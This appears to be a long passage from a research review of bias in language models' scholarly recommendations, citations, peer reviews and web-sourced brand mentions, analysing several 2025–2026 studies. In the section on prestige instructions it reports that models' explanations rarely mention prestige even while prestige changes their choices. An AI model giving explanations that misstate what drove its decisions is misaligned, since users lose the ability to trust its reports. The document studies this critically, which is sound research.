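### Does a changed choice mean a preference for fame?

Jinadu and colleagues count every changed choice as authority bias, but only 40.9 percent of the changed choices in the flipped version went to a paper with a higher status score. Models can also react to labels that have little to do with fame. *Same Text, Different Filename* found that changing only a document's filename could shift a model's rating of the writing, though in no clear direction.

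Randomness may also account for some of the changes. The researchers ran each prompt only once, at the models' default settings, so they don't know how often a model would pick a different paper if given the same list again.

The 21.7 percent in the boosted version is a rough upper limit on the rate of random changes, because it also includes any changes that the inflated cues caused. Randomness is therefore unlikely to explain the further 17.5 points in the flipped version.

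The share of recommendations that went to each group of papers is better evidence, because random changes would mostly cancel out and leave the shares as they were. In the original version, the high-standing papers made up 30 percent of the candidates and received 52.1 percent of the recommendations. In the flipped version, the same papers received only 32.5 percent. The share going to the low-standing papers, which were 20 percent of the candidates, rose from 11.8 to 20.2 percent. The models were clearly following the cues to some extent.

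A rough calculation separates the effect of the cues from the effect of the text. Suppose the two simply add up, and that every high-standing paper lost as much in the flipped version as it had gained from its true cues. Write t for the advantage that these papers get from their text and c for the advantage from their cues, both in percentage points:

30 + t + c = 52.1

30 + t − c = 32.5

Adding the equations gives t = 12.3, and subtracting them gives c = 9.8. On these assumptions, the text accounts for a little more than half of the advantage and the cues for the rest. But each list had three high-standing papers and only two low-standing ones, so some high-standing papers may have kept their cues, in which case c is larger than 9.8. The titles and abstracts were also real, so a model could recognise a famous paper without its citation count, and t would then include some of the effect of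 fame.

This shift is hard to reconcile with the 40.9 percent figure, possibly because the count compares the new choice with the old paper's true status. Since the models usually started from a high-standing paper, most changes would then be to a lower-standing one.

The boosted version is less convincing evidence that models favor high-status papers. Of the choices that changed, 68.2 percent went to a paper with a higher status score, which Jinadu and colleagues call direct evidence of attraction to authority. But boosted papers received only 27.1 percent of all recommendations, 1.06 times the 25.6 percent expected from random choice. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them less often than chance.

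The boosted papers should be compared with how often the models chose the same papers before the boost, which the study does not report. Chance is a poor baseline because papers of middling standing, shown with their true cues, made up 30 percent of the candidates but received only 20.8 percent of the recommendations. A boosted paper that models chose as often as chance may therefore have gained a good deal.

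Its account of the boosted lists is also inconsistent. The text describes one boosted paper of middling standing per list, but a chance rate of 25.6 percent implies two or three. All the papers of middling standing received 22.8 percent of the recommendations in this version, which is less than the share reported for the boosted papers alone. The flipped version is much better evidence that status matters.

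### Which cues matter

Jinadu and colleagues compared the status cues in a pilot where all ten entries on a list had the same title and abstract and differed only in those cues. The venue had the most influence, with 35 percent of the total weight, followed by the authors' median h-index (29 percent), their highest h-index (19 percent), the citation count (14 percent) and the institution (3 percent).

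This ranking comes from three small open models, so it may not hold for GPT-5.4. The models also had to choose among ten identical abstracts, so they could use only the cues or the order of the list. The pilot therefore shows how models break ties, not how large a difference in text they would overlook for a better venue. Even with identical abstracts, the cues predicted the choices only weakly. However, *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the ranking. It varied journal and institution separately and found that the journal mattered more.

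Models' preference for a venue can depend on the paper's subject, not just the venue's fame. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models pairs of papers with the same meaning but different venues. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for health papers but only 19 percent for computer vision papers. They seem to have associated the journal with its subject, as a well-informed reader would. Some venues, such as *PNAS* and *Nature Human Behaviour*, nevertheless ranked highly in every field.

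Khan and colleagues also replaced venue names with the h5-index, which is the h-index of the papers a venue published in the last five years. The models consistently preferred the higher number. Other credentials had less consistent effects. With news outlets, models responded differently to "K years old" and "established in year Y", even though the two phrases mean the same thing.

Larger models had stronger preferences in these tests, but in the experiment by Jinadu and colleagues, the most capable models changed their choices least. Both results may be right. A larger model has probably learned more about which venues are prestigious, and this affects its choices when the texts are identical. It is probably also better at judging which of ten different papers answers the question, so it relies less on the venue when the texts differ.

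In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) used a design that deals with both randomness and direction. They paired search results that met the same requirements, one from a website the model tended to favour and one from a website it tended to avoid. For scholarly questions, most of the twelve models favoured the preprint repository arXiv and the proceedings of major conferences, and avoided Medium, Reddit and YouTube.

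The researchers then swapped the web addresses and showed each pair in both orders, so random changes would cancel out. In scholarly search, models chose a text 8.8 to 21.4 percentage points more often when it had the favoured address. A 20-point gap corresponds to a 60–40 split.

Song and colleagues also showed how a model could learn such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with an invented shop. One shop had the better product in 80 percent of the training pairs. After training, the models chose that shop about 70 to 75 percent of the time even when the two products were equally good, although they had not been rewarded for preferring the shop. If good papers usually appear in prestigious venues, a model that learns to pick good papers could learn to favour those venues in the same way.

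### Telling a model to ignore prestige

Jinadu and colleagues tried to correct the model's bias toward prestige with two instructions. The mild one was to judge only technical merit and relevance and not to consider fame, institutions, h-indices or citation counts. The strong one was to ignore all signs of prestige and judge the abstract alone.

| Instruction | Choices that changed when flipped | Explanations that mentioned authority |
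|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction reduced the changes by 12.9 points, and it helped with all eight models. The mild instruction made little difference overall, but the rate of changes rose in the three most capable models: from 21.2 to 26.0 percent for GPT-5.4, from 27.6 to 32.0 percent for Gemini and from 26.4 to 28.8 percent for Claude. None of these increases is statistically significant alone, but the three together are (p = 0.02).

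The two instructions differ in content as well as strength. Only the strong one mentioned venues, which had the most influence in the pilot. A model that followed the mild instruction literally could have ignored the citation counts and relied more on the venue. That might explain the increase, but nobody has tested it.

Neither instruction had much effect in the boosted version, where the rate of change was 21.8 percent with the neutral instruction and 21.0 percent with the strong one. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that instructions don't protect a model against inflated credentials. But most of the changes in this version may have been random, and an instruction about prestige would not affect random changes.

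The strong instruction cut mentions of authority by about three quarters but cut the number of changed choices by less than a third. A user who looked for prestige in the model's explanations would think the problem had shrunk more than it had. The comparison is rough, because the count of mentions includes words such as "impactful" and "recent", and no instruction could have removed the random changes. But GPT-5.4 mentioned authority in only 8.3 percent of its explanations while changing 22.4 percent of its choices, so explanations are a poor guide to what influences a model.

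Other experiments also found that general instructions have little effect. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news outlet, but this did little to reduce their preferences and sometimes strengthened them. In a shopping test, Song and colleagues told five models that the source had nothing to do with the price, which changed how often they chose the favoured shop by at most 1.3 points. Adding the missing price, the same for both products, made models choose the favoured shop 3 to 28 points less often. Models seem to have used the shop's name to guess what the description left out. For a research paper, the equivalent might be to supply the full text, which Jinadu and colleagues suggest could reduce the effect they found.

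Developers can also remove the cues before the model sees them. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for peer review, where software can strip out names and affiliations more reliably than an editor can hide them from a human reviewer. Removing them doesn't help if the model recognises the paper. GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of ten recent papers before the researchers altered the titles and abstracts.

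### Models as peer reviewers

A model reviewing a paper scores it alone instead of choosing between papers, so it can give two versions of the same paper the same score, and often does. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth et al., 2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, changing one detail about the author at a time. Replacing a highly ranked university with a lower-ranked one left the final rating unchanged in 65 to 97 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and on whether the conference had accepted the paper.

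When the ratings did differ, every model favoured the highly ranked university more often. For papers the conference had rejected, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the version from the highly ranked university higher in 26.9 percent of comparisons and the other version higher in 7.6 percent. The smaller figure gives some idea of how often ratings differ for reasons other than rank.

Some models gave their reasons. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

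The same study calculated a finer rating from the probabilities a model assigned to each possible score. By this measure, Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6 percent of comparisons for accepted papers, compared with 4.3 percent in its final ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias. But a difference of 0.01 points counts as favouring one university, so the figure shows how common the preference is, not how large.

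The effect of universities seems to contradict the pilot by Jinadu and colleagues, where institutions hardly mattered. This is probably because models in the pilot also saw venues, citation counts and h-indices, which are better signs of a paper's standing, while the reviewing models saw only a name and a university. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave the author 100 publications in leading venues instead of none, models raised their ratings in roughly 20 to 50 percent of comparisons and seldom lowered them.

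Howell and colleagues tested fewer papers but collected far more responses, 402,500 in total. GPT-4o mini assessed ten articles from *PNAS*, with invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. When the author was at a little-known university, the model's quality scores were 1.0 percent lower as editor and 0.6 percent lower as reviewer. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7 to 7.2 percent, but the statistical evidence for that increase was weak. The lower editor scores appeared in all three fields and remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

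All ten articles were good enough for a leading journal, so few were at risk of rejection. Status could matter more for a borderline paper. In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the model QwQ-32B would have accepted 21.4 percent of the rejected papers if they came from a highly ranked university and 17.5 percent if they came from a lower-ranked one.

Other studies of model reviewers vary from a clear effect to none:

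| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) | Author's reputation, from low to high | Ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points in four of five recent models |
| *When AI reviews science* (2026) | Institution's prestige, high or low | Scores rose by 0.25 points on average for prestigious institutions and fell by more for lesser-known ones |
| *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) | Prestigious, less prestigious or hidden author | No significant difference in scores or in the errors found, in two models |

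The wording of the cue may explain some of the variation. Some prompts explicitly call a paper's source prestigious, while others name a real university and rely on the model to associate it with prestige. In the third study, Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.44 with a prestigious author and 7.38 with a less prestigious one, a gap too small to matter for most papers.

None of these experiments shows that models amplify human bias. Human reviewers' recommendations to reject the Nobel laureate's manuscript differed by 42 percentage points depending on whether it carried the laureate's name or an unknown economist's. The gap was half a point in the test by Howell and colleagues, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the manuscripts were different and a laureate and an unknown economist are much further apart than two universities. Howell and colleagues say they can't tell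 whether the model amplifies the human pattern, because no people reviewed the same papers.

### Men's and women's names

Swapping names can also show whether a model favours a group of authors regardless of their fame. In *Who Gets Cited?*, Jiangen He (2026) took 660 articles from 22 fields and replaced the real author names in their references with invented men's or women's names. Four models then chose the ten most relevant references from lists of 20, 30 or 48. Each reference appeared in the same list position with men's names and with women's names.

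When a list had equal numbers of men and women, no model favoured either. When the numbers were unequal, GPT-4o chose a higher proportion of men than the list contained. Three of the four models, including GPT-4o, favoured men on lists of 30 or more where men were the majority. Instructions to avoid bias reduced it only a little.

This differs from attraction to famous names, since every author was invented. It matters for the concentration of credit because most fields don't have equal numbers of men and women. All the candidates came from the article's own reference list, so a model that picks too many men makes the selection less balanced than the human authors' list. However, the experiment shows only what happens when each paper has authors of a single gender, while real lists mix names and other cues.

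### When is status good evidence?

These experiments show that status cues can change a model's choice. That may not be a fault, because people have good reasons to consider where a paper appeared. A reader who has seen only the abstract doesn't know whether the data are sound, but a selective journal has at least asked referees to check.

Howell and colleagues argue that status carried no information in their experiment, because the text was identical under every name. They conclude that the model treated affiliation as a mark of rank and not as evidence about the paper. Their argument holds within the experiment, but the model had no way to detect that the names were random, and the same cue might have been informative elsewhere. Swapping names shows that status caused the change but can't show that using status was unreasonable.

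What a swap can't measure is whether the model gives status the right weight. Suppose that 80 percent of the papers in a selective venue hold up, compared with 60 percent in a less selective one. The odds are then 4 to 1 for a paper in the first venue and 1.5 to 1 for a paper in the second. Now suppose that the second paper has some feature, such as public data, that is three times as common among papers that hold up as among those that don't, and that nothing in the first paper changes its odds. The second paper's odds become

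1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to 1

which is slightly better than 4 to 1. A reader who still picked the first paper because of its venue would be giving status too much weight. The more a reader can learn from the paper itself, the less the venue should count.

Song and colleagues came closest to testing this. They compared pairs of search results where one met every requirement the other did, plus one more. In scholarly search, when the better result came from an avoided website and the worse one from a favoured website, models that chose just one picked the worse result 48 to 70 percent of the time. When the websites were swapped, they picked the worse result 1 to 9 percent of the time.

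That isn't necessarily too much weight on the source, because the researchers' requirements covered only what a paper was about and didn't require a result to be a paper. Someone who asks for research on a method may reasonably prefer a conference paper that misses one detail to a Reddit thread that mentions everything.

Status is also weaker evidence of quality when it partly reflects other things. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) points out that if readers treat a journal's rank as a mark of credibility, scholars whom leading journals exclude for reasons other than credibility also lose authority. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) examines a sample of finance papers from a conference. The authors' schools and past publications did not predict which of these papers would be published, so a model would have gained nothing by using standing to rank them, although author standing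 does predict publication among finance working papers in general. The model in that study could see the authors' names, but their standing did not explain the information in its scores about the papers.

Other requests require some judgement about sources. When two documents contradict each other, a model may have little information besides their sources for choosing between them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) study how source labels affect the model's answer in such cases in *Whose Facts Win?*. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether preferences for sources are desirable, since such preferences could steer users towards reliable work or keep them from finding anything new.

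One way to tell the difference is to follow the papers that lose out. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) does this for human decisions at a machine-learning conference. It tests whether, among rejected papers with the same review scores, those by disadvantaged authors later did better. If they did, the conference had probably set a higher bar for them. Researchers could follow the papers that a model passes over in the same way, but they would need a measure of success that does not depend on fame, such as whether other laboratories can repeat the result. Citations are less suitable because a famous author's paper tends to collect more of them whether or not it is better.

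## Concentration when names and citation counts are hidden

Language models still spread credit unevenly when every sign of status is hidden. Jinadu and colleagues found that models respond to status cues when a prompt contains them. Alemohammad and colleagues removed these cues in their selection test of 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The models still repeatedly selected some papers and passed over others.

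### Thirty papers, ten citations

Each prompt listed 30 papers chosen at random from the 120, with real abstracts but invented authors and years. The model had to write about knowledge distillation and cite at most ten of the listed papers. Half the prompts asked for a review of what is known, and half for an argument supporting a position. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered the same 120 prompts and nearly always cited the full ten. Invented references were rare, and the researchers removed them.

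An indifferent chooser treats all 30 papers alike, so each has the same chance p of getting a citation. The 30 chances must add up to the ten citations available:

30p = 10, so p = 10/30 = 1/3

Each paper appears in about 30 of the 120 prompts, so indifferent choice gives it about ten citations in all.

The tenth of papers that each model cited most received between 23.3 and 30.2 percent of its citations, compared with the 15.6 percent expected if it had chosen without preference. A share of 30.2 percent is about 30 citations for each of the twelve papers, but the average paper appeared in only about 30 prompts. The model with that share must have cited these papers in most of the prompts that contained them.

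Concentration looks milder when measured by the HHI. Based on the study's figures for how much reference lists overlap, the average model's HHI is about 0.014, compared with 0.0091 for indifferent choice. Credit spread evenly over 71 papers would give the first figure, and over 110 papers the second. Credit was clearly uneven, but it wasn't limited to a handful of papers.

The models also left more papers uncited than an indifferent chooser would. Depending on the model, between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers were never cited, while none of 4,000 simulations of indifferent choice left more than one paper uncited. An indifferent chooser would pass over a given paper 30 times in a row with a probability of (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000.

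A single user might not notice this. When GPT-5 mini answered the same prompts again, about seven of its ten citations stayed the same, compared with about three expected by chance. Across all 120 prompts, though, the rate at which it cited each paper was almost identical between runs (correlation 0.97).

The results depend heavily on the limit of ten citations. In a pilot with no limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the pattern from random choice. The models may still have had preferences that the pilot had little room to show. A paper can get at most one citation each time it appears, so a favourite can get only 1.2 times the average when a model cites 25 of 30 papers, compared with three times the average when it cites ten. The pilot does suggest that the models treated most of the papers as fit to cite and showed their preferences only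 when they had to leave some out. Few authors face such a strict limit, but a student who asks for a single source sets a stricter one.

### Eleven models, much the same favourites

To compare the models, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how often each model cited a paper when that paper appeared, then subtracted the rate expected from random choice. A paper that a model cited in 24 of 30 appearances (80%) would score 80 − 33 = 47 percentage points. Each model's 120 scores, one per paper, describe its preferences.

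The models' preferences were very similar, with an average correlation between two models of 0.71 after correction for sampling noise. A single set of scores, which each model followed to varying degrees, explained 68 to 73 percent of the variation across models. Models from the same company agreed only a little more (0.77 to 0.83) than models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70).

The agreement also appears in individual decisions. All eleven models cited the same listed paper in 2.5 percent of cases, and none cited it in 19 percent. If each model had chosen independently with a one-in-three chance of citing the paper, all eleven would have cited it about once in 177,000 cases, and none would have cited it in about 1.2 percent.

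### Why mixing models helps only a little

Members of a community could spread credit more widely by using different models if each model had its own favourites, but this helps less when the models share favourites.

If papers were chosen uniformly at random from the pool of 120, two ten-paper reference lists for different prompts would share 10 × 10/120 = 0.83 papers on average. Two lists by the same model shared about 0.50 more. This excess is proportional to the excess in the HHI, so it measures the same concentration.

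Suppose that a fraction c of the excess comes from preferences that all models share, and the rest from preferences peculiar to each model. In an equal mix of L models, the peculiar part shrinks but the shared part stays:

remaining excess = c + (1 − c)/L

If c is the average correlation, 0.71, a mix of eleven models should keep 0.71 + 0.29/11, or about 74 percent. The researchers measured 72 percent.

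They also searched for the best mix of models, choosing the proportions on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half. This mix still had about 55 percent of the average model's excess. It used only the three of the eleven models that concentrated credit least. The best single model had 60 percent, so most of the improvement came from choosing a less concentrated model and very little from combining models.

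### It is the text that the models respond to

Without status cues, the models' preferences could still depend on the wording of the abstracts, the order of the list or the invented names. Alemohammad and colleagues tested each possibility, mostly with GPT-5 mini.

A model might have memorised the exact words of a well-known abstract. To check this, all eleven models rewrote the 120 titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini repeated the test with each set. Four of the sets changed nearly all the wording but kept the meaning, and GPT-5 mini's preferences on them had a noise-corrected correlation of 0.96 to 1.00 with its original ones. The correlation was lowest, at about 0.92, for two sets in which the rewriting model had summarised the abstracts and lost some of the content.

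The researchers then moved each title and abstract to a different entry in the experiment. The entry kept its surname, year, position in the lists and set of prompts, and only the text changed. If text is what counts, a popular abstract should stay popular wherever it goes. They fitted the equation

new score = a × (old score of the text) + b × (old score of the entry)

and found an average a of 0.905 and b of 0.033. The text therefore accounted for 0.905/(0.905 + 0.033), or 96 percent, of what they could predict. A repeat with GPT-4.1 mini gave 98 percent.

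The invented surnames had a small effect, much smaller than that of the text. Changing only the surname and year accounted for between 5 and 6 percent of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences and 2.6 percent in GPT-4.1 mini's. Most of this came from the surname, even though it was random. Neither its length nor its first letter explained the effect. Using more prompts doesn't average the effect out, because a paper keeps the same name in every prompt, as it would with real authors.

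The models favoured papers about the core method over papers that apply it. *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features* was among the favourites, while the models neglected a paper on detecting objects in 3D. The researchers built a rough index that counts words such as "teacher", "student" and "logit" and subtracts words such as "video", "speech" and "medical". It had a correlation of 0.54 with the models' shared preferences, but the researchers chose the word lists after the main experiment, so the index is more a description than a test. A separate statistical model used only the titles and abstracts, and its predictions for papers it was not fitted to had a correlation of 0.47 with the shared preferences.

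### Relevance and the eight experts

A preference for core methods could simply be a preference for relevant papers. Every prompt had the topic "Knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning", but the pool included papers such as *Learning Perception-Aware Agile Flight in Cluttered Environments* and *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft*. Citing a paper on how distillation works instead of these is arguably the right choice for a review of knowledge distillation. Prompts about robotics or games would presumably have led models to favour different papers, so credit might be less concentrated across the varied questions that real users ask.

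Alemohammad and colleagues reject this explanation because eight experts who saw the same abstracts showed no such preference. In the 53 prompts the experts completed, their top tenth of papers received 18.9 percent of the citations, compared with 18.7 percent for indifferent choice. Their lists overlapped with those of the leading models no more than chance would produce. The experts only picked papers, whereas the models had to write an article, so the researchers also had the models just list their picks for the same prompts. The models' top-tenth shares then ranged from 22.9 to 34.5 percent.

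Pooling the experts doesn't seem to explain this result. The expert who completed 41 of the 53 prompts had a top-decile share of 19.6 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for indifferent choice. The other seven experts completed too few prompts for us to say much about them.

The result is so even that it raises doubt about whether the experts chose carefully. Their choices in one half of the prompts hardly predicted their choices in the other half (the correlation was 0.03). An expert who considered the drone paper off topic would presumably skip it every time, and a few such judgements would create a stable preference over dozens of prompts. The forty-one prompts contain 1,230 abstracts, and an expert who got tired and began to pick without much thought would produce the same pattern as one with no preference.

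The test could also have missed a weak preference among the experts. The researchers estimate, as a rough bound, that the experts' preferences could be up to 7.5 percent as strong as the average model's. They measure strength as a variance, so this figure understates the possible preference. The average model's citation rates typically differed from indifferent choice by about 24 percentage points, and the experts' rates could have differed by up to about 7 points. The experts' scores also had a correlation of 0.26 with the index of core methods, which hints that they leaned slightly the same way.

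The evidence that models concentrate credit in this task is much stronger than the evidence that they do so more than people would, because the human comparison comes mostly from one person.

### Does the credit go to famous papers?

The pool holds only papers with 50 to 500 citations, so it leaves out much of the famous work that models tend to recall. The result therefore shows that models concentrate credit on some papers, but not that they favor famous ones.

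The shared preferences could still be linked to fame within the pool, because a paper with 500 citations is ten times as well cited as one with 50. The study relates these preferences to each paper's subject and method but not to its real citation count. Its appendix lists all 120 titles, so other researchers could look up the counts and check.

The counts would also allow a second comparison with people. Human authors have already distributed citations among these 120 papers, and they can't have done so evenly, since the counts vary up to tenfold. Suppose that the number of papers with k citations is proportional to 1/k² between 50 and 500, a slightly heavier tail than Jeong and colleagues measured in whole fields. The top tenth of the papers would then be those with at least 263 citations, and their share of all the citations would be

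ln(500/263) / ln(500/50) = 0.28

or 28 percent, well within the range of the models' top-decile shares. The assumed distribution is only illustrative. The human figure would also include the effects of a paper's age and its authors' fame, while part of the models' figure is luck. But it is quite possible that models amplify concentration relative to the eight experts and merely reproduce it relative to the literature. Even equal shares could go to different papers.

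Some evidence suggests that human authors don't simply choose the most cited paper on a subject. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) describes a search system that ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to a query. The researchers tested whether adding a bonus for highly cited sources helped the system find the works cited in review papers. The bonus generally made the results worse, which suggests that the review authors had no strong preference for highly cited work among papers on similar subjects. The test could have missed a weaker preference, because the bonus also promotes famous papers that don't fit the query.

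### When model-written papers join the pool

Alemohammad and colleagues also tested what happens as model-written papers fill the literature. They ran the test for twelve rounds with four OpenAI and four Google models, leaving out the Claude models because they kept exceeding the limit of ten citations. After each round, 120 papers written by a model joined the pool, which grew from 120 to 1,440. Every prompt still showed 30 papers chosen at random.

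A citation did not make a paper more likely to appear again, so this is not a simulation of cumulative advantage. Any preference had to come from the papers' content or from the prompt.

By the last round, the top tenth of papers received between 31.1 and 40.3 percent of the citations, about 2 to 11 percentage points more than the 29.1 percent for indifferent choice. The excess was similar when the researchers counted only the model-written papers.

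When a real paper appeared in a prompt, its average chance of being cited rose from 33 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the last. But the number of citations to real papers fell from 9.87 to 1.53 per prompt, because the average prompt in the last round contained only 2.4 real papers.

The rise can happen without any change in the model's preferences. Suppose a model picks one paper from a list of 30 and gives each real paper three times the weight of a model-written one. If all 30 papers are real, each has a 1/30 chance of being picked, or 3.3 percent. If only three are real, the weights add up to 3 × 3 + 27 = 36, and each real paper has a 3/36 chance, or 8.3 percent. The chance rises because 27 of the papers on the list now have a third of the weight of a real one.

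The researchers tested this by comparing prompts from the same round that happened to contain different numbers of real papers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, each additional real paper in a prompt lowered another real paper's chance of being cited by about 3 percentage points. All eight models showed a drop, though for two of them it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Scarcity explains only part of the rise. In the second round, when half the pool was still real, models cited real and model-written papers at almost the same rate. A strong, fixed preference for real papers should have appeared straight away. Models also cited later model-written papers less often. In the last round, they cited papers from the first batch 40 percent of the time when those papers appeared, compared with 33 percent for the second batch and about 28 percent for the later ones. Each batch drew on the papers in the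 previous round's prompts, so later batches drew increasingly on other model-written papers. They may have been worse as a result, which may partly explain why real papers gained.

### Remembered consensus or shared judgement

Alemohammad and colleagues leave open two explanations for the shared preferences. The models may have absorbed from their training text a consensus about which papers and ideas to cite, or they may have independently arrived at similar judgements of what a citable paper reads like. Under the first explanation, a model could favour well-cited papers even with every status cue hidden. A new, unknown paper could do as well as those papers under the second explanation, if its abstract had the right content.

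Testing a model on rewritten papers doesn't rule out the possibility that it recognises them. A researcher who knows a paper can recognise it from a paraphrase, and a model may be able to do the same.

Several studies suggest that models seldom connect an abstract with facts about the paper. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) cites research indicating that models seem unable to identify where and when an individual article appeared or who wrote it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that models identified only 12 to 18 percent of high-profile retracted articles from their titles and abstracts, even though the training text probably mentioned the retractions repeatedly. However, GPT-4o mini named who wrote six of the ten papers used by Howell and colleagues. A model may also favour an idea because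 it is familiar, even if the model can't state any facts about the paper.

Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, tested whether models remember highly cited papers better. They gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the papers' citation counts. The correlation was higher, at 0.19, for papers from 2024. Most of these had at most two citations when the models' training ended, so the models can't simply have memorised the counts. Shen and colleagues suggest that widely discussed papers leave a stronger trace in the training text and later collect more citations. That would be a kind of absorbed consensus, but with a correlation this weak, memory of individual papers is unlikely to explain such strong preferences. But the papers in the distillation pool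 are older, so models have had more chance to learn about them.

Text alone also contains a good deal of information about future citations. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a network to predict citations from a paper's title, abstract and date. For papers from 2021, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the citations the papers received over five years. The network learned from citation records what a citable paper reads like. Language models could have learned something similar, in which case the two explanations partly overlap, because the models would have learned the consensus as a general pattern and would apply it to papers they had never seen.

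The repeated rounds give some evidence that the models relied on memory. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.68 for real papers but only 0.20 for model-written ones, which could not have been in any model's training data. If the models used a shared general standard for what is worth citing, one might expect agreement on both. But the correlation could also be lower because every model-written paper answered a prompt on the same broad topic, so these papers probably lacked the contrast between core methods and applications that the models had agreed on.

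A better test would use real papers published after the models' training ended, with the same mix of core and applied work. If the models still agreed on which papers to choose, memory of those papers couldn't be the reason. Researchers could also pair papers with similar abstracts but very different citation counts. A model that relied only on the text should show little preference between them, so consistently choosing the more cited paper would suggest that the model had learned something about that paper in training.

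Neither test would show where a model's general sense of what is worth citing came from. To find out, researchers could train two small models on the same scientific text, removing the citations and reference lists for one of them, much as Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents to test the recall of facts. If only the model trained with the citations favoured core-method papers, the preference would have come from human citation habits.

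## What models cite when they search the web

A model with a search tool can look for the young group's protein paper instead of having to remember it, but fame can still affect whether the student sees the paper. The model writes search queries, a search engine ranks pages, the model opens some of them, and then cites a few of those. A well-known source could have an advantage at any of these four stages, and most studies observe only the last one.

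### From question to citation

The most detailed evidence comes from shopping questions. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. Most were about home internet in the United States, and the rest about business software. They then sent the questions again to ChatGPT's model, GPT-5.4 nano, through an interface that reveals its search queries and the ranked results. GPT-5.4 nano is a small model, so larger ones may search differently.

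The model turned each home internet question into about four short queries and added a brand the user had not named to 28 percent of them. It wrote a brand into its queries 67 percent of the time when it would have recommended that brand for the same question without searching, compared with 11 percent for other brands. What a model remembers can therefore influence a search before any results come back. For business software, where the model knew few of the companies, it added a brand to only 3 percent of its queries.

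The search returned 26 pages per question on average, and the model cited three. It cited 44 percent of the pages ranked first but only 3.5 percent of those ranked 11th to 20th. The ranking was very different from Google's. Google's top 50 results for the same queries did not include 97 percent of the pages, although about half came from websites that did appear there.

Links from other websites are the web's nearest equivalent of academic citations. Among pages on the same website, those with more such links received more citations from models, mainly from Gemini. Chen and Koudas counted the links after the citations, so they can't say whether the links or the citations came first.

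At the last stage, pages from websites the model would have named without searching had 1.6 times the odds of being cited as other pages at the same rank. Some of the benefit of a high rank came from the order in which the model saw the sources. When the researchers showed eight sources in different orders, ChatGPT's model cited a source 60 percent of the time if it came first and 43 percent if it came last. Gemini's model cited a source about equally often in every position.

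Small advantages at several stages can combine into a large one. If a famous paper is 1.3 times as likely as an obscure one to get through each of the four stages, it is 1.3⁴, or about 2.9, times as likely to be cited. An experiment that gives the model a fixed list of papers would measure only the advantage at the last stage, a factor of 1.3.

But the pages cited in live search also vary a lot from one answer to the next. When ChatGPT's model was asked the same question twice in one day, only 15 percent of the cited pages were the same. A thousand students who asked the same question could therefore see many different sources, even if each answer favoured familiar websites.

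### Brands the model already knows

Researchers have tested the effect of a known name most thoroughly with brands. Recommending products differs from citing scholarship, but a model learns brand names from its training text much as it learns authors' names.

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked versions of GPT, Gemini and Perplexity 80 Italian shopping questions on sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel. They asked each question with and without web search, and with and without a description of the buyer, ten times each way. The 19,200 answers mentioned 1,176 brands often enough to study. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for it on Google.

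With search on, the most popular fifth of brands received between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand, depending on the engine. Search did not reduce this preference. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. One reason may be that GPT put popular brands into its first query, before it had seen any results. In travel, 45 percent of the most popular brands it later mentioned were in that first query, compared with 7 percent of the least popular. In insurance the figures were 8 and 1 percent, and there was no clear difference in the other two sectors.

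The audit does not compare the engines with ordinary search, so it shows that they favour popular brands but not that they do so more than ordinary search does. It also leaves out brands that the engines rarely mentioned, which probably makes the advantage of popular brands look smaller than it is.

More specific requests weakened the preference somewhat. When requests described the buyer's budget and experience, a tenfold increase in popularity brought between 0.80 and 0.89 extra mentions per hundred answers, down from 0.98. A student who explains what the protein paper is for might likewise get a less predictable answer.

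A brand can also get credit in the text without a link. Chen and Koudas found that 46 percent of the brands ChatGPT introduced into its answers appeared on none of the pages it cited. But Monaco and colleagues found that for 95.5 percent of GPT's brand mentions, the brand's name appeared in at least one of the sources returned with the answer. Part of the difference may be that they used GPT-5.5 instead of the small GPT-5.4 nano, and its answers came with more sources (4.6 on average, compared with 2.0).

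To find out whether the name itself matters, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages and asked for a ranking, with search turned off. The researchers changed only the brand and product names on one page. Its average rank worsened from 3.21 with the real names to 3.65 with invented ones. A popular brand's name helped no more than a less popular brand's, and both did better than an invented one. The models seem to have favoured names they recognised, famous or not.

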